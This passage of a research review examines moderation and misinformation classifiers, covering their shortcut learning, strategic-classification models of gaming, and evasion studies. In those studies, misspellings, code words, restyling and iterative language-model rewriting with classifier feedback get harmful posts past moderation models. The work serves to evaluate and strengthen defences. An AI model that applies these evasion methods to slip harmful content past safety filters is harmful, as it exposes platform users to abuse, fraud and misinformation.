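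They report results as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement with the labels, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong. The classifier in the earlier example of 1,000 posts has an MCC of 0.70. If it flagged nothing, its accuracy would still be 90%, but by convention its MCC would be 0.

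The team trained DeBERTa on articles split at random and then on six other kinds of split, each of which held out certain articles for testing. Two of these six kinds had two versions. The middle column below gives the MCC on new articles of the kinds seen in training, and the right-hand column gives the MCC on the held-out articles.

| Articles kept for the test | MCC, familiar kind | MCC, kept back |
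|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The score is only 0.46 even on the random split, far below the near-perfect results on datasets such as ISOT. It drops by about 0.1 on unfamiliar publishers. The largest fall, from 0.56 to 0.19, occurs when the training data contains no right-leaning publishers. Conspiracy sites are easy to recognise even without examples in training, possibly because they write about different subjects. Questionable publishers are harder to recognise, and the team suggests this is because they deliberately imitate reliable ones.

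Results for other years vary widely, with little loss between 2020 and 2022 but a large loss for 2017. This variation resembles the pattern of publisher overlap between years.

The classifier reached an MCC of 0.46 on COVID-19, even though the pandemic brought many new words and claims. The publishers were familiar and probably wrote about the pandemic in their usual way, which may explain the result. Because the labels describe publishers, the score does not show that the classifier could distinguish true claims about the virus from false ones.

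Political leaning also affected accuracy when the training data included every kind of publisher. The team's statistical model estimated typical accuracy at 93% for reliable centrist publishers, 86% for reliable left-leaning ones and 79% for reliable right-leaning ones. The classifier would wrongly mark about 21% of articles from a typical reliable right-leaning publisher as unreliable, three times the share for a centrist one. It also recognised only 31% of articles from questionable right-leaning publishers, compared with 46% for those on the left. The classifier seems to have had more trouble telling reliable from unreliable publishers on the right. If it had simply treated right-wing language as a sign of unreliability, it should have caught more of the articles from questionable right-leaning publishers.

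### How much the classifier relies on knowing the publisher

To test whether an article's text reveals its publisher, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same type of model to name the publisher. It reached an MCC of only 0.18 and succeeded mainly with the most prolific publishers. On this evidence, the misinformation classifier can't have reached its MCC of 0.46 only by identifying each publisher and memorizing its rating.

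The team also retrained the classifier 15 times on articles from 2021, leaving out different publishers each time. For most publishers, its confidence in the correct label changed little when their articles were left out, evidently because it had learned something from similar publishers. The significant changes were mostly for large, reliable outlets such as the BBC and CBS News.

These checks make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out broader shortcuts. Naming one publisher out of hundreds is much harder than recognising a type of publisher, such as a partisan or alternative health site. A classifier can use the features that such sites share without being able to tell them apart. The team had also removed the most obvious clues, which many other datasets still contain.

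When the training data included only the most prolific publisher for each type of rating, the average performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5. The training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles, so a lack of data was not the main problem. With so few publishers, the classifier could do well by learning each one's habits, which were of little use on other publishers. ISOT has the same weakness because all its true articles come from Reuters.

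### Whether false texts have a style of their own

Some researchers argue that style is more than a shortcut. *Fake News in Sheep’s Clothing* (2023) cites the Undeutsch hypothesis from psychology, which holds that people express genuine and invented statements differently, and notes that reputable news sources aim for a balanced tone. Other research that Xiao and Mayer cite finds more emotional language and a less varied vocabulary in misinformation. If such differences are real and stable, a classifier can legitimately use them as evidence, though not as proof. Critics in psychology and linguistics doubt that wording can reveal whether a statement is true.

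The scores for unfamiliar publishers give the first view some support. An MCC of 0.37 is well above chance, so articles from unreliable publishers share some features that a classifier can detect in the text. Verhoeven and colleagues also read 157 articles and judged 30 not credible by journalistic standards. Of those 30, 26 came from questionable or conspiracy publishers. The publisher label therefore has some connection to credibility, although this check measured journalistic practice and did not establish whether each claim was true.

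But the traces people usually propose are weak signals. The same team had a language model rate how subjective and emotional the articles were. Unreliable publishers were less likely to write objectively, but about 73% of all articles were at least partly subjective, and emotional language depended more on a publisher's political leaning than on its reliability. A classifier that uses an angry tone as a sign of falsehood would therefore flag many accurate opinion pieces.

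Style can also indicate that a publisher is careless without revealing which of its articles are false. The edited Reuters articles had no stylistic trace of their errors. They are an artificial case, since few people spread misinformation by changing the numbers in agency reports, but an honest mistake in a normal news report looks much the same. Anyone who wants to hide a false claim can restyle it. Style is most useful for finding low-quality publishers or choosing articles for a person to check, and is much weaker evidence that a particular article is false.

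### Large language models on the same tests

Large language models can judge an article without training on a misinformation dataset. In the experiment with reversed wording, Wan and colleagues prompted two such models, Mistral and Llama 3. Mistral's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 54.3% and Llama 3's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%, while the trained classifiers' accuracy fell sharply. The team takes this as a sign that large language models respond more to meaning. A simpler explanation is that these two had never trained on the altered articles, so they couldn't have learned the shortcut from them. On the original data, they were also much less accurate than the trained classifiers and not far above guessing.

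Verhoeven and colleagues found that a small version of Llama 3 reached an MCC of 0.25 on misinfo-general, compared with 0.46 for the trained DeBERTa. Llama took about 70 hours to classify the articles on one graphics processor, whereas each DeBERTa classifier took about 12.5 hours to train and test. On a balanced sample of 28,000 articles, two newer models that reason in writing before they answer outperformed the trained classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reached 0.46 and DeepSeek Reasoner 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the classifier. More capable models have since appeared and may score higher.

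The reasoning models may also have used a publisher shortcut. Their written reasoning often referred to publishers and people quoted in the article, and information about their reputations was in the training data. Reputation can be useful, and human readers rely on it too. But it helps the models predict a publisher's rating even if they can't evaluate the article, and it helps little with a new publisher. The team therefore thinks the scores overstate how well these models would handle unfamiliar material.

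## Gaming as a strategic response to a classifier

If a classifier relies on tone or house style, someone can reword a false post to lower its score without changing what the post claims. This is gaming, like a drug seller's use of an emoji to disguise an offer, because the content still has the property the rule targets.

### Compliance, improvement and accidents

A seller who deletes the offer has complied, since the post no longer breaks the rule. The classifier may give the same low score to a post that keeps the offer but is reworded to avoid detection, so the score doesn't distinguish compliance from gaming.

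In practice, people respond to classifiers both by changing their behaviour and by evading detection. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, describe an earlier randomised trial on Twitter in which prompts to reconsider offensive replies led people to send fewer of them, both at that moment and later. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) covers 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the chat filter had blocked before. These users tried code words and altered spellings, and refined them from message to message. The researchers chose users by how often the filter had flagged them, so the study doesn't show what share of all users try to evade it.

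Improvement is a change in whatever produces the posts, such as a news site hiring a fact-checker. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) compare improvement to studying for a test. A student can raise a score by learning the material, by memorising tricks for that test format or by cheating, but the teacher wants only the first.

Misclassification is accidental when the author wasn't responding to the classifier. A teenager may make a threat in slang that is too new for the training data, and someone else may use the same slang to avoid the filter. The two posts can be identical, but only the teenager would have written the same thing without the classifier, which an outsider often can't establish from one post. The difference affects the remedy, because new training examples fix the accident, whereas people who are gaming the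 filter will probably switch to another word.

### Coded words, satire and added articles

Whether coded wording counts as gaming depends on whether the post has the property that the rule targets. Members of a support group may write "unalive" instead of "suicide" so that a filter doesn't remove their posts. If the rule bans encouraging suicide, they are protecting themselves from a false positive rather than gaming, because their posts don't encourage it. If the rule bans any discussion of suicide, the same substitution is gaming, although the rule may be a bad one. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use coded wording to get past moderation they consider excessive. According to *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), people also use coded language for hate speech on TikTok, including codes carried by sound.

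Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming more broadly, as changing the classifier's decision without changing the true label. The support group would count as gaming under that definition, since its posts were harmless before and after. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word usually carries a moral judgement from the operator's point of view, and they cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that users can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a system treats them.

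Suppose a rule targets false claims that people are likely to believe. A satirist who adds a clear "satire" label to an invented story is complying honestly if readers then understand that it is a joke. A hoaxer who puts the word where the classifier will detect it but readers won't notice it is gaming the classifier, because the story still deceives people.

A publisher that adds accurate articles to raise its rating is a harder case. Suppose 30 of its 100 articles are false and it publishes 200 accurate ones. The false share drops from 30% to 10%. If the target is the publisher's overall reliability, the publisher has improved, whatever its motive. But if a platform uses the rating to judge single articles, the publisher has gamed the classifier, because the original 30 articles are still false and now get a better score.

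### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study these responses as strategic classification, a name taken from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). Its opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure.

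The model is a game with two players. Applied to moderation, it runs as follows:

1. The platform commits to a rule f, where f(x) is 1 if a post with features x stays up and −1 if the platform removes it.
2. The author, who knows the rule, may change the features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The author picks the x′ that gives the highest value of f(x′) − c(x, x′).
3. The platform scores a success if its decision on the altered post is the right one for the original post.

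An author gains 2 by moving from −1 to 1, so they alter a post only if some acceptable version costs less than 2. The platform can work this out in advance and choose its rule accordingly. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and anticipates the other's reply.

The cost of a change can include lost usefulness as well as money. A spammer can easily delete a link to malware, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. Hardt and colleagues assume in their main result that the cost is "separable", meaning that it equals a value for the new version minus a value for the old one, or zero if the result is negative. The platform then does best with a single threshold on the cost scale, which it makes stricter to allow for the changes that authors would find worth making. An algorithm can quickly find a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. *PAC-Learning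 for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that the threshold result depends on this special class of costs. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers altered their reviews only slightly and the assumed costs of altering a review were partly wrong. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' changes and chose the costs themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often real spammers get past a filter.

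The model also excludes honest compliance. The platform's success depends on the original post, so removing an insult counts the same as disguising it. Kleinberg and Raghavan criticise this line of work for tending to treat all strategic effort as undesirable.

### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.7, and authors can lower a score by at most 0.2 without spoiling the post for their purposes. Violating posts that originally scored up to 0.9 then escape. To stop them, the platform can move the threshold to 0.5, so that any post that started above 0.7 still ends up above the line. The effect on 1,000 posts depends on where the posts started:

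| Original score | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 10 | 820 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40 | 15 |
| Above 0.9 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

These are the results if authors alter a post whenever that would save it, except where the table gives a different response:

| Threshold and response | Violating posts removed | Honest posts removed | Honest posts altered |
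|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, nobody alters posts | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.7, all authors respond | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5, all authors respond | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5, only violators respond | 70 | 80 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.5 and everyone responding, the platform removes exactly the posts it would have removed at 0.7 without gaming. The confusion matrix is therefore the same, but it doesn't show that 60 honest authors had to reword posts that were fine. If those authors don't know they need to reword their posts, the posts are removed and precision falls from 78% to 47%. Violators have more reason to study the filter than people who don't expect trouble with it, so the outcome in the last row is a realistic risk.

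### The cost to honest authors

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this side effect as "social burden", the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to get the right decision. For moderation, with Y = 0 for posts that don't break the rule, it is:

burden = E[ lowest c(x, x′) at which x′ stays up | Y = 0 ]

The measure includes people who would not change their posts to avoid removal. In the example, suppose the burden on an author is the amount by which they have to lower their post's score, and honest posts in the top three bands score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 increases the total reduction honest authors need from 2.75 points to 12.75, more than four times as much.

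Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally under certain conditions on costs, mainly that looking more deserving costs more and looking less deserving costs nothing. If a platform starts from the threshold that would be most accurate without gaming, any change that improves accuracy under gaming also raises the burden. The most accurate threshold is therefore not necessarily the best, and they recommend considering the whole range between the threshold that ignores gaming and the one that fully anticipates it.

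The burden can also differ between groups. One group's honest members may start with lower scores, as when a classifier treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness and non-native speakers make more of them. Or the groups may start with the same scores, but each change takes one group more effort. If it takes that group κ times as much effort, the gap in burden is (κ − 1) times the other group's burden, so the gap grows whenever the platform becomes stricter. Milli and colleagues illustrated the first kind of inequality with 301,536 real American credit scores, though they assumed how much effort it takes to raise a score. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did.

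### Which features authors can game

Miller and colleagues explain gaming by the direction of cause and effect. Changing a feature can change the target only if the feature is one of the target's causes. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who respond to the rule become better programmers. If skilled people just happen to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without becoming more skilled.

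Misinformation classifiers trained on proxy labels learn shortcuts such as an alarmed tone or house style. A feature that merely correlates with the target is useful for prediction as long as authors ignore it, but once they have a reason to change it, they can do so without changing the target. For example, an alarmed tone may accompany false claims, but an author can calm the tone and leave the claim false. If the rule bans a particular slur, however, the word itself is the violation, so an author who deletes it has complied.

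However, a feature that is only an effect of the target can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to change the effect is to change its cause. For example, a platform might rate publishers by how many of their articles fail fact-checks. Failed checks don't cause articles to be false, but a publisher that can't influence the fact-checkers may find that the easiest way to avoid failures is to check its articles more carefully.

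A platform can also combine features so that gaming each one pays less than improving. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site that ranks by ratings and number of visitors. The restaurant can pay for good reviews, pay people to visit, or improve its food, which raises both measures. Suppose a day spent on the food adds 2 points to each measure, while a day spent on faking adds 3 points to one of them:

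- If the site uses only ratings, faking brings 3 points and better food brings 2.
- If it averages both measures, faking brings 1.5 points and better food still brings 2.

If faking added 5 points instead, the restaurant could split the day between the two kinds of faking and gain 2.5 on each measure, more than better food would add. No weighting would then make better food the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule under which better features never lower the score can encourage the desired effort if and only if nobody can redirect that effort into something else that improves the features more.

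To apply this, a platform has to know which features are causes. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out the direction of cause and effect between the features and the target. A platform generally can't work that out from data on past posts without running experiments. Miller and colleagues also show that the same difficulty affects the kind of cost function that Milli and colleagues assume.

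### A model of moderation and harmful trends

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, adapt the game to social media. In their model, authors don't start with a violation that they want to hide. They start with something they want to express, x, and exaggerate it to gain attention from a harmful trend. The filter f gives each post a harmfulness score, and posts with f(z) ≤ 0 stay up. An author who publishes z gets:

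utility = 1[f(z) ≤ 0] · (z · e) − c · ‖z − x‖²

The first term is the attention the author gains by moving in the trend's direction e, provided the post stays up. The second is the penalty for departing from the original intention. Without a filter, the author would publish z′ = x + e/(2c), where a small further step would add as much penalty as attention.

If the filter allows z′, the author publishes it. If the filter allows x but not z′, the author moves the post to the allowed point closest to z′, which is on the filter's boundary. If the filter allows neither, the author either moves the post to the boundary or leaves it as it is and lets the filter remove it, whichever gives the higher utility.

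Ahmadi and colleagues define distortion as the squared distance between x and the published post, and count it as zero if x itself was not allowed. In a one-dimensional version with e = 1, c = 1 and a boundary at 0.7, four authors would respond as follows:

| Intended post x | Preferred post z′ | Published post | Distortion without filter | Distortion with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
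| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | not counted | 0 |
| 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6, removed | not counted | 0 |

The filter makes the second author exaggerate less. The third author tones down a post that was over the line from the start, which Ahmadi and colleagues regard as beneficial. To protect free speech, they limit the share of authors whose preferred post z′ the filter would reject. By that standard, the filter restricts three of these four authors, even though it removes only one post.

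The aims of reducing distortion and allowing more content conflict. In a toy example, posts are spread evenly over a disc, the trend points to the right, and the filter blocks everything to the right of a vertical line. When the line is at the far left, the filter rejects nearly everyone's original post, so there is hardly any distortion left to reduce. When it is at the far right, hardly any author reaches it. The reduction in distortion peaks in between, where many authors are near the line, but the share of content that the filter allows keeps rising as the line moves right.

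Finding the best filter under a free-speech limit is NP-hard even for straight-line boundaries, because it resembles the problem of placing a line as close as possible to as many points as possible while limiting how many fall on the wrong side. No fast method can solve every case exactly unless P = NP, but useful approximations are still possible. Ahmadi and colleagues found reasonable filters by adding a penalty for restricted posts and adjusting the boundary in small steps. They tested this only on artificial data, mainly sets of 500 points.

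The model has no true labels, so the filter's score is its only measure of harm. A post that scores below the threshold counts as acceptable, even if its author only disguised the harm. Hardt and colleagues' model counts every alteration as gaming, whereas this one counts a flagged author's move to the threshold as compliance. Neither model can represent a platform where some authors remove the insult and others hide it.

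### How realistic the assumptions are

Both models assume that authors know the rule, but many don't. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that users often believe one system, "the algorithm", controls both reach and removal. People who have to guess at a rule can't respond to it precisely, and some will change harmless posts for no benefit.

Notifying users that their content was removed seems to affect what they post next. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people became less likely to post similar comments after the platform removed one and told them. Hiding comments without telling their authors had no significant effect. Grüning and Katsaros also ran two trials on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, each with 100,000 users. One filter cut views of offensive comments by 12%, and the other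 cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but neither significantly changed how much offensive content users created. These trials are weaker evidence about gaming than they seem, because they randomised which viewers had a filter, not whose posts were hidden. Authors in both groups had their posts hidden from the same viewers.

Keeping the rule secret is only a partial defence. Hardt and colleagues, like Kleinberg and Raghavan, warn that outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions, as the Roblox users did by trial and error. Secrecy also favours insiders, such as the self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues, who mention this case, suggest tightening the threshold gradually because such knowledge spreads gradually. Newer work such as *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*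 (2025) models people who only partly understand the classifier. If the platform retrains on posts that authors altered in response to its classifier, the classifier has changed its own training data, which is a performative shift.

The assumption that the platform knows how much effort gaming takes is harder to defend. A code word takes effort to invent and spread, but once a community understands it, the next author can use it with almost none. The effort required also determines who games the classifier. In the model from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold choose easy manipulation with an uncertain result over harder improvement with a certain one. A platform that underestimates how easily authors can alter posts will set too lenient a threshold, and one that overestimates it will burden honest authors needlessly.

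Ahmadi and colleagues also assume that the allowed region is convex, meaning that any post lying between two allowed posts is allowed too. Satire violates this assumption. A sober report and an obvious parody are both allowed, but a moderately exaggerated story between them may mislead people. Its author could get past an accurate filter by either toning the story down or making it absurd, and the closest allowed version might be in either direction.

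## Tests of how classifiers withstand evasion

To find out how easily authors can lower a post's score without removing the violation, researchers alter rule-breaking posts and count how many the classifier still flags. In a static test, they prepare the altered posts in advance and give every classifier the same set. In an adaptive test, the person or program altering a post sees the classifier's decision and can try again. Static tests take little work to run and make classifiers easy to compare, but a classifier may pass one and still fail against an author who keeps rewording a blocked post.

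### Toxicity and hate speech

Much of the early work tested Perspective, a tool from Google and its Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered the spelling of abusive words in nine sample phrases, which lowered the scores from 79–91% to 2–20%. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) found that simple automatic alterations weakened seven hate speech classifiers as well as Perspective. Classifiers that read single characters withstood these changes better than those that read whole words, and training on altered posts helped only partly.

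Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short test cases for 29 skills. Perspective recognised 98.6% of the plainest statements of hatred but only 68% to 89% of hateful posts with altered spelling. It also wrongly flagged more than 80% of posts that quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found serious shortcomings in Perspective after an update to its model. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that, when work on the paper began, the tool had not improved significantly since Hosseini's tests.

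*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which repeated a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, found that OpenAI's newer moderation model resisted evasion somewhat better than the one it replaced. The tests used 120 hateful texts that language models had written and three classifiers had flagged. Software altered each text repeatedly to get it past a classifier. The attacks' success rates were about 5 percentage points lower on average against the newer model, and 13 points lower for a method that leaves references to the targeted group unchanged. The 13-point drop is more informative, because a text that no longer names the group may no longer be hate speech. But even the least effective method got 67% of the texts in a fresh random sample past the newer model.

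The replication also exposed a flaw in the original sample. Shen and colleagues had used a lower threshold to select texts than to count evasions, so 6 of the 120 texts counted as evasions before anyone had altered them. Success rates were about 6 points lower with the new sample.

### News rewritten in another style

A misinformation classifier that relies on house style should be easy to mislead with restyled articles. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi tested this with 13 classifiers and three datasets by having GPT-3.5 rewrite false articles in the style of a mainstream news outlet and true ones in the style of a tabloid.

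They report the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Their figure is the average of the F1 scores for true and for false articles. Half the articles in each dataset are false, so random guessing would score about 50%. The largest fall was 38 points, for the language model Llama 2 on LUN, a dataset of reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. On GossipCop, several classifiers lost only about 3 points. The table compares RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with SheepDog, a classifier that the team designed to ignore style:

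| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (political news) | 87.4% | 76.2% | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| GossipCop (celebrity news) | 74.1% | 71.0% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| LUN | 82.1% | 52.5% | 93.0% | 85.6% |

SheepDog regained less than half of what RoBERTa had lost on PolitiFact and all of it on the other two datasets. Its training minimises the sum of three errors:

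L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

SheepDog's training loss has three terms. The first is the usual gap between an article's score and its label. For the second, a language model rewrites each training article in a sober tone and in a sensational one, and the term grows if the original and the two rewrites get different scores. The third compares SheepDog's reasons for calling an article false, such as a lack of credible sources, with reasons that a language model has given. Nearly all the benefit came from the rewrites. SheepDog scored 53.3% on restyled LUN articles when trained without them, hardly better than RoBERTa, and 84.8% when trained without the reasons.

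Familiarity with GPT-3.5's way of rewriting can't explain most of SheepDog's gain, even though GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the test articles. SheepDog still scored 81.9% on restyled LUN articles when Llama 2 supplied the training material instead.

The drops in F1 score don't measure how many false articles would escape detection, because Wu and colleagues restyled the true articles too, while someone gaming a classifier would restyle only the false ones. The drops therefore combine missed false articles with wrongly flagged true ones. The articles also weren't revised in response to SheepDog's decisions.

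### Evading detection and being understood

An author who disguises a post still needs readers to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this as a trade-off. "Algospeak" is wording that people use to get past automated moderation while remaining clear to other people. Let d be the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of readers who understand the post, and D(d) the probability that the classifier flags it. The author does best at the value of d that gives the highest

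U(d) · (1 − D(d))

Both U and D fall as d rises. Fillies and colleagues model understanding with an S-shaped curve:

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the amount of alteration at which only half the readers still understand, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. Readers who share a lot of slang have a higher β. These invented numbers show how the trade-off works for a post with up to five altered words:

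| Altered words | Readers who understand | Chance of detection | Expected share of readers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 14% |
| 2 | 85% | 60% | 34% |
| 3 | 60% | 35% | 39% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 9% |

A post's author can lower the chance of detection to 10% by altering words, but then hardly anyone understands the post. Altering three words works best, but even then the post reaches only 39% of its intended readers on average. This trade-off limits people who want a wide audience, such as someone spreading a false rumour, much more than a drug seller whose few customers already know the code.

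Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short sentences containing misinformation about COVID-19. GPT-4o picked the six words in each sentence that mattered most for recognising it as misinformation. A researcher altered these words in order of importance, making five versions of each sentence with about 10% to about 50% of it changed. Repeating this with seven kinds of alteration, including code words, paraphrases and altered spelling, produced 700 items. Seven language models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, classified each item as containing misinformation or not. The study measured understanding by how well the same models restored the original words in a separate task.

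Detection fell significantly with more alteration in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and kind of alteration, and understanding fell significantly in 33. The kind of alteration generally mattered more than the model. Respellings that keep a word's sound hardly affected most models, whereas code words reduced detection fastest. The team estimated that detection dropped to half after roughly two to four code words, depending on the model, but that the models' ability to restore the originals dropped to half after only about one. If people read as these models do, code words would make a text unintelligible to most readers before getting it past the classifier. The estimates are rough, and the paper gives both 2.7 and 3.7 code words as the detection threshold for GPT-4o mini.

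The study had no human readers, however, and people may not read as these models do. Its measure of understanding is also strict, because a restored word had to be at least 95% similar to the original, whereas a person can follow a paraphrase without knowing which word it replaced. People who use a code every day would understand more than a model that has never seen it, while outsiders might understand less. The study therefore supports the general shape of the trade-off better than the exact point at which readers stop understanding the author. All 700 items come from 20 English sentences on one subject, and GPT-4o had recognised all 20 as misinformation before they were altered.

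### Adaptive tests on posts that had escaped moderation

Jian and colleagues started from 5,002 posts that real users had disguised, collected from Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms. All had got past the platforms' moderation until other users reported them. The posts cover advertising that lures users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. The team sorted them into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises.

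In each of twelve rounds, a language model rewrote the posts in a group, and the moderation model under test decided whether to block the rewrites. Another check scored how well the harmful meaning had survived. The system then revised its approach and kept the revision only if the group's overall result improved. A rewrite counted as a success if it got past the moderation model and scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for preserved meaning. For comparison, the team also submitted the 5,002 posts without further rewriting.

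| Moderation model | Missed without rewriting | Successful evasion after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

A static test with the same posts would have shown less than half the failure rate. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography.

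The other six of the thirteen models were three small open models and a fine-tuned version of each. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, here 5,000 expert-labelled posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. Fine-tuning helped little, lowering the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 92.2% to 89.1% but raising it slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 91.2% to 91.4%, and for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 90.6% to 92.5%. A larger training set, or one that included the new rewrites, might have helped more.

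The 80.3% figure covers only posts that had already defeated one moderation system. The collection leaves out posts that platforms catch easily, so the figure is not the share of all harmful posts that get through. Without further rewriting, the seven strongest models caught about 62% of these posts. The test doesn't measure false positives, so a model that blocked everything would get a perfect result. The posts are in Chinese, which has its own ways of disguising words. Newer, untested models may do better.

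The result also depends heavily on the model doing the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard rewriting model succeeded with 73.0% of posts, Qwen3-32B with 39.9% and GPT-5.5 with 12.3%. GPT-5.5's rate was low mostly because it refused the task or produced harmless text. A capable author without such restrictions is therefore a bigger threat than one who relies on a commercial chatbot.

A language model also judged whether the harmful meaning had survived. People checked 438 rewrites that had got past moderation. The judge had counted 272 of them as still harmful, and people agreed on 228. It had rejected the other 166, but people found harm in 128 of those. Jian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as a lower bound, but whether they are one depends on how many rejected rewrites had got past moderation. If the same error rates apply to the seven strongest models, people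 would put the success rate between about 67% and 83%.

### Account signals, rate limits and human review

Platforms can reply that these tests isolate the text classifier, whereas platforms also look at the account, limit how often it can post and send some cases to human reviewers. Some evidence supports each of these defences, but none of the tests above measured a platform's defences as a whole.

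Limits on the number of attempts should help, because adaptive evasion needs feedback. In the tests by Becker and colleagues, most methods needed more than 100 queries per text. At Perspective's free quota of one request a second, that would take only a couple of minutes. On a social network, however, each attempt may be a visible post from an account that moderators can suspend. Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail the filter, but they did not test this. Limits do less against methods that need few attempts, such as paraphrasing, which took about 16 queries on average but succeeded less often. Outsiders can also train a copy of a classifier and test alterations on the copy. The copies in the replication agreed with the originals in 92% to 95% of cases.

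Jian and colleagues also took rewrites that the system had developed against one moderation model and submitted them unchanged to another. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with more than 70% when the system could adapt to the model itself. The same models missed 32% to 37% of the posts without any rewriting. Without feedback from the real classifier, evaders would thus have lost about half of the gain from rewriting.

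The evidence for human review is indirect. Users reported all 5,002 posts in that collection, so people recognised what the platforms' systems had missed. But the collection excludes posts that nobody reported, so it can't show what share of disguised posts people catch. In the check of the automated judge, people found that 356 of the 438 rewrites still conveyed the harmful meaning. Professional reviewers could probably recognise many such posts too, but a successfully disguised post reaches them only if someone reports it or another system flags it.

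Account signals can still help a classifier catch a reworded post, because rewording doesn't change the account's age, logins or posting pattern. Meta's examples of a fake shop and a stolen account show that the approach can work, but the company gave no error rates. Evaders can adapt their accounts too, as when a new group of trolls avoids contact with known ones. These signals are likely to help most against spam and fraud, which usually require repeated activity, and least against an ordinary user who posts one false claim in careful wording.

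## Drift in content, labels and rules

A classifier can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to evade it. Engineers train it on past posts and run it on new ones, and in the meantime people start discussing new subjects, words gain new meanings and companies change their rules.

### Four kinds of change

As before, x stands for everything the classifier receives about a post, and Y is 1 if the post has the target property. At time t, the overall pattern of posts splits into two parts:

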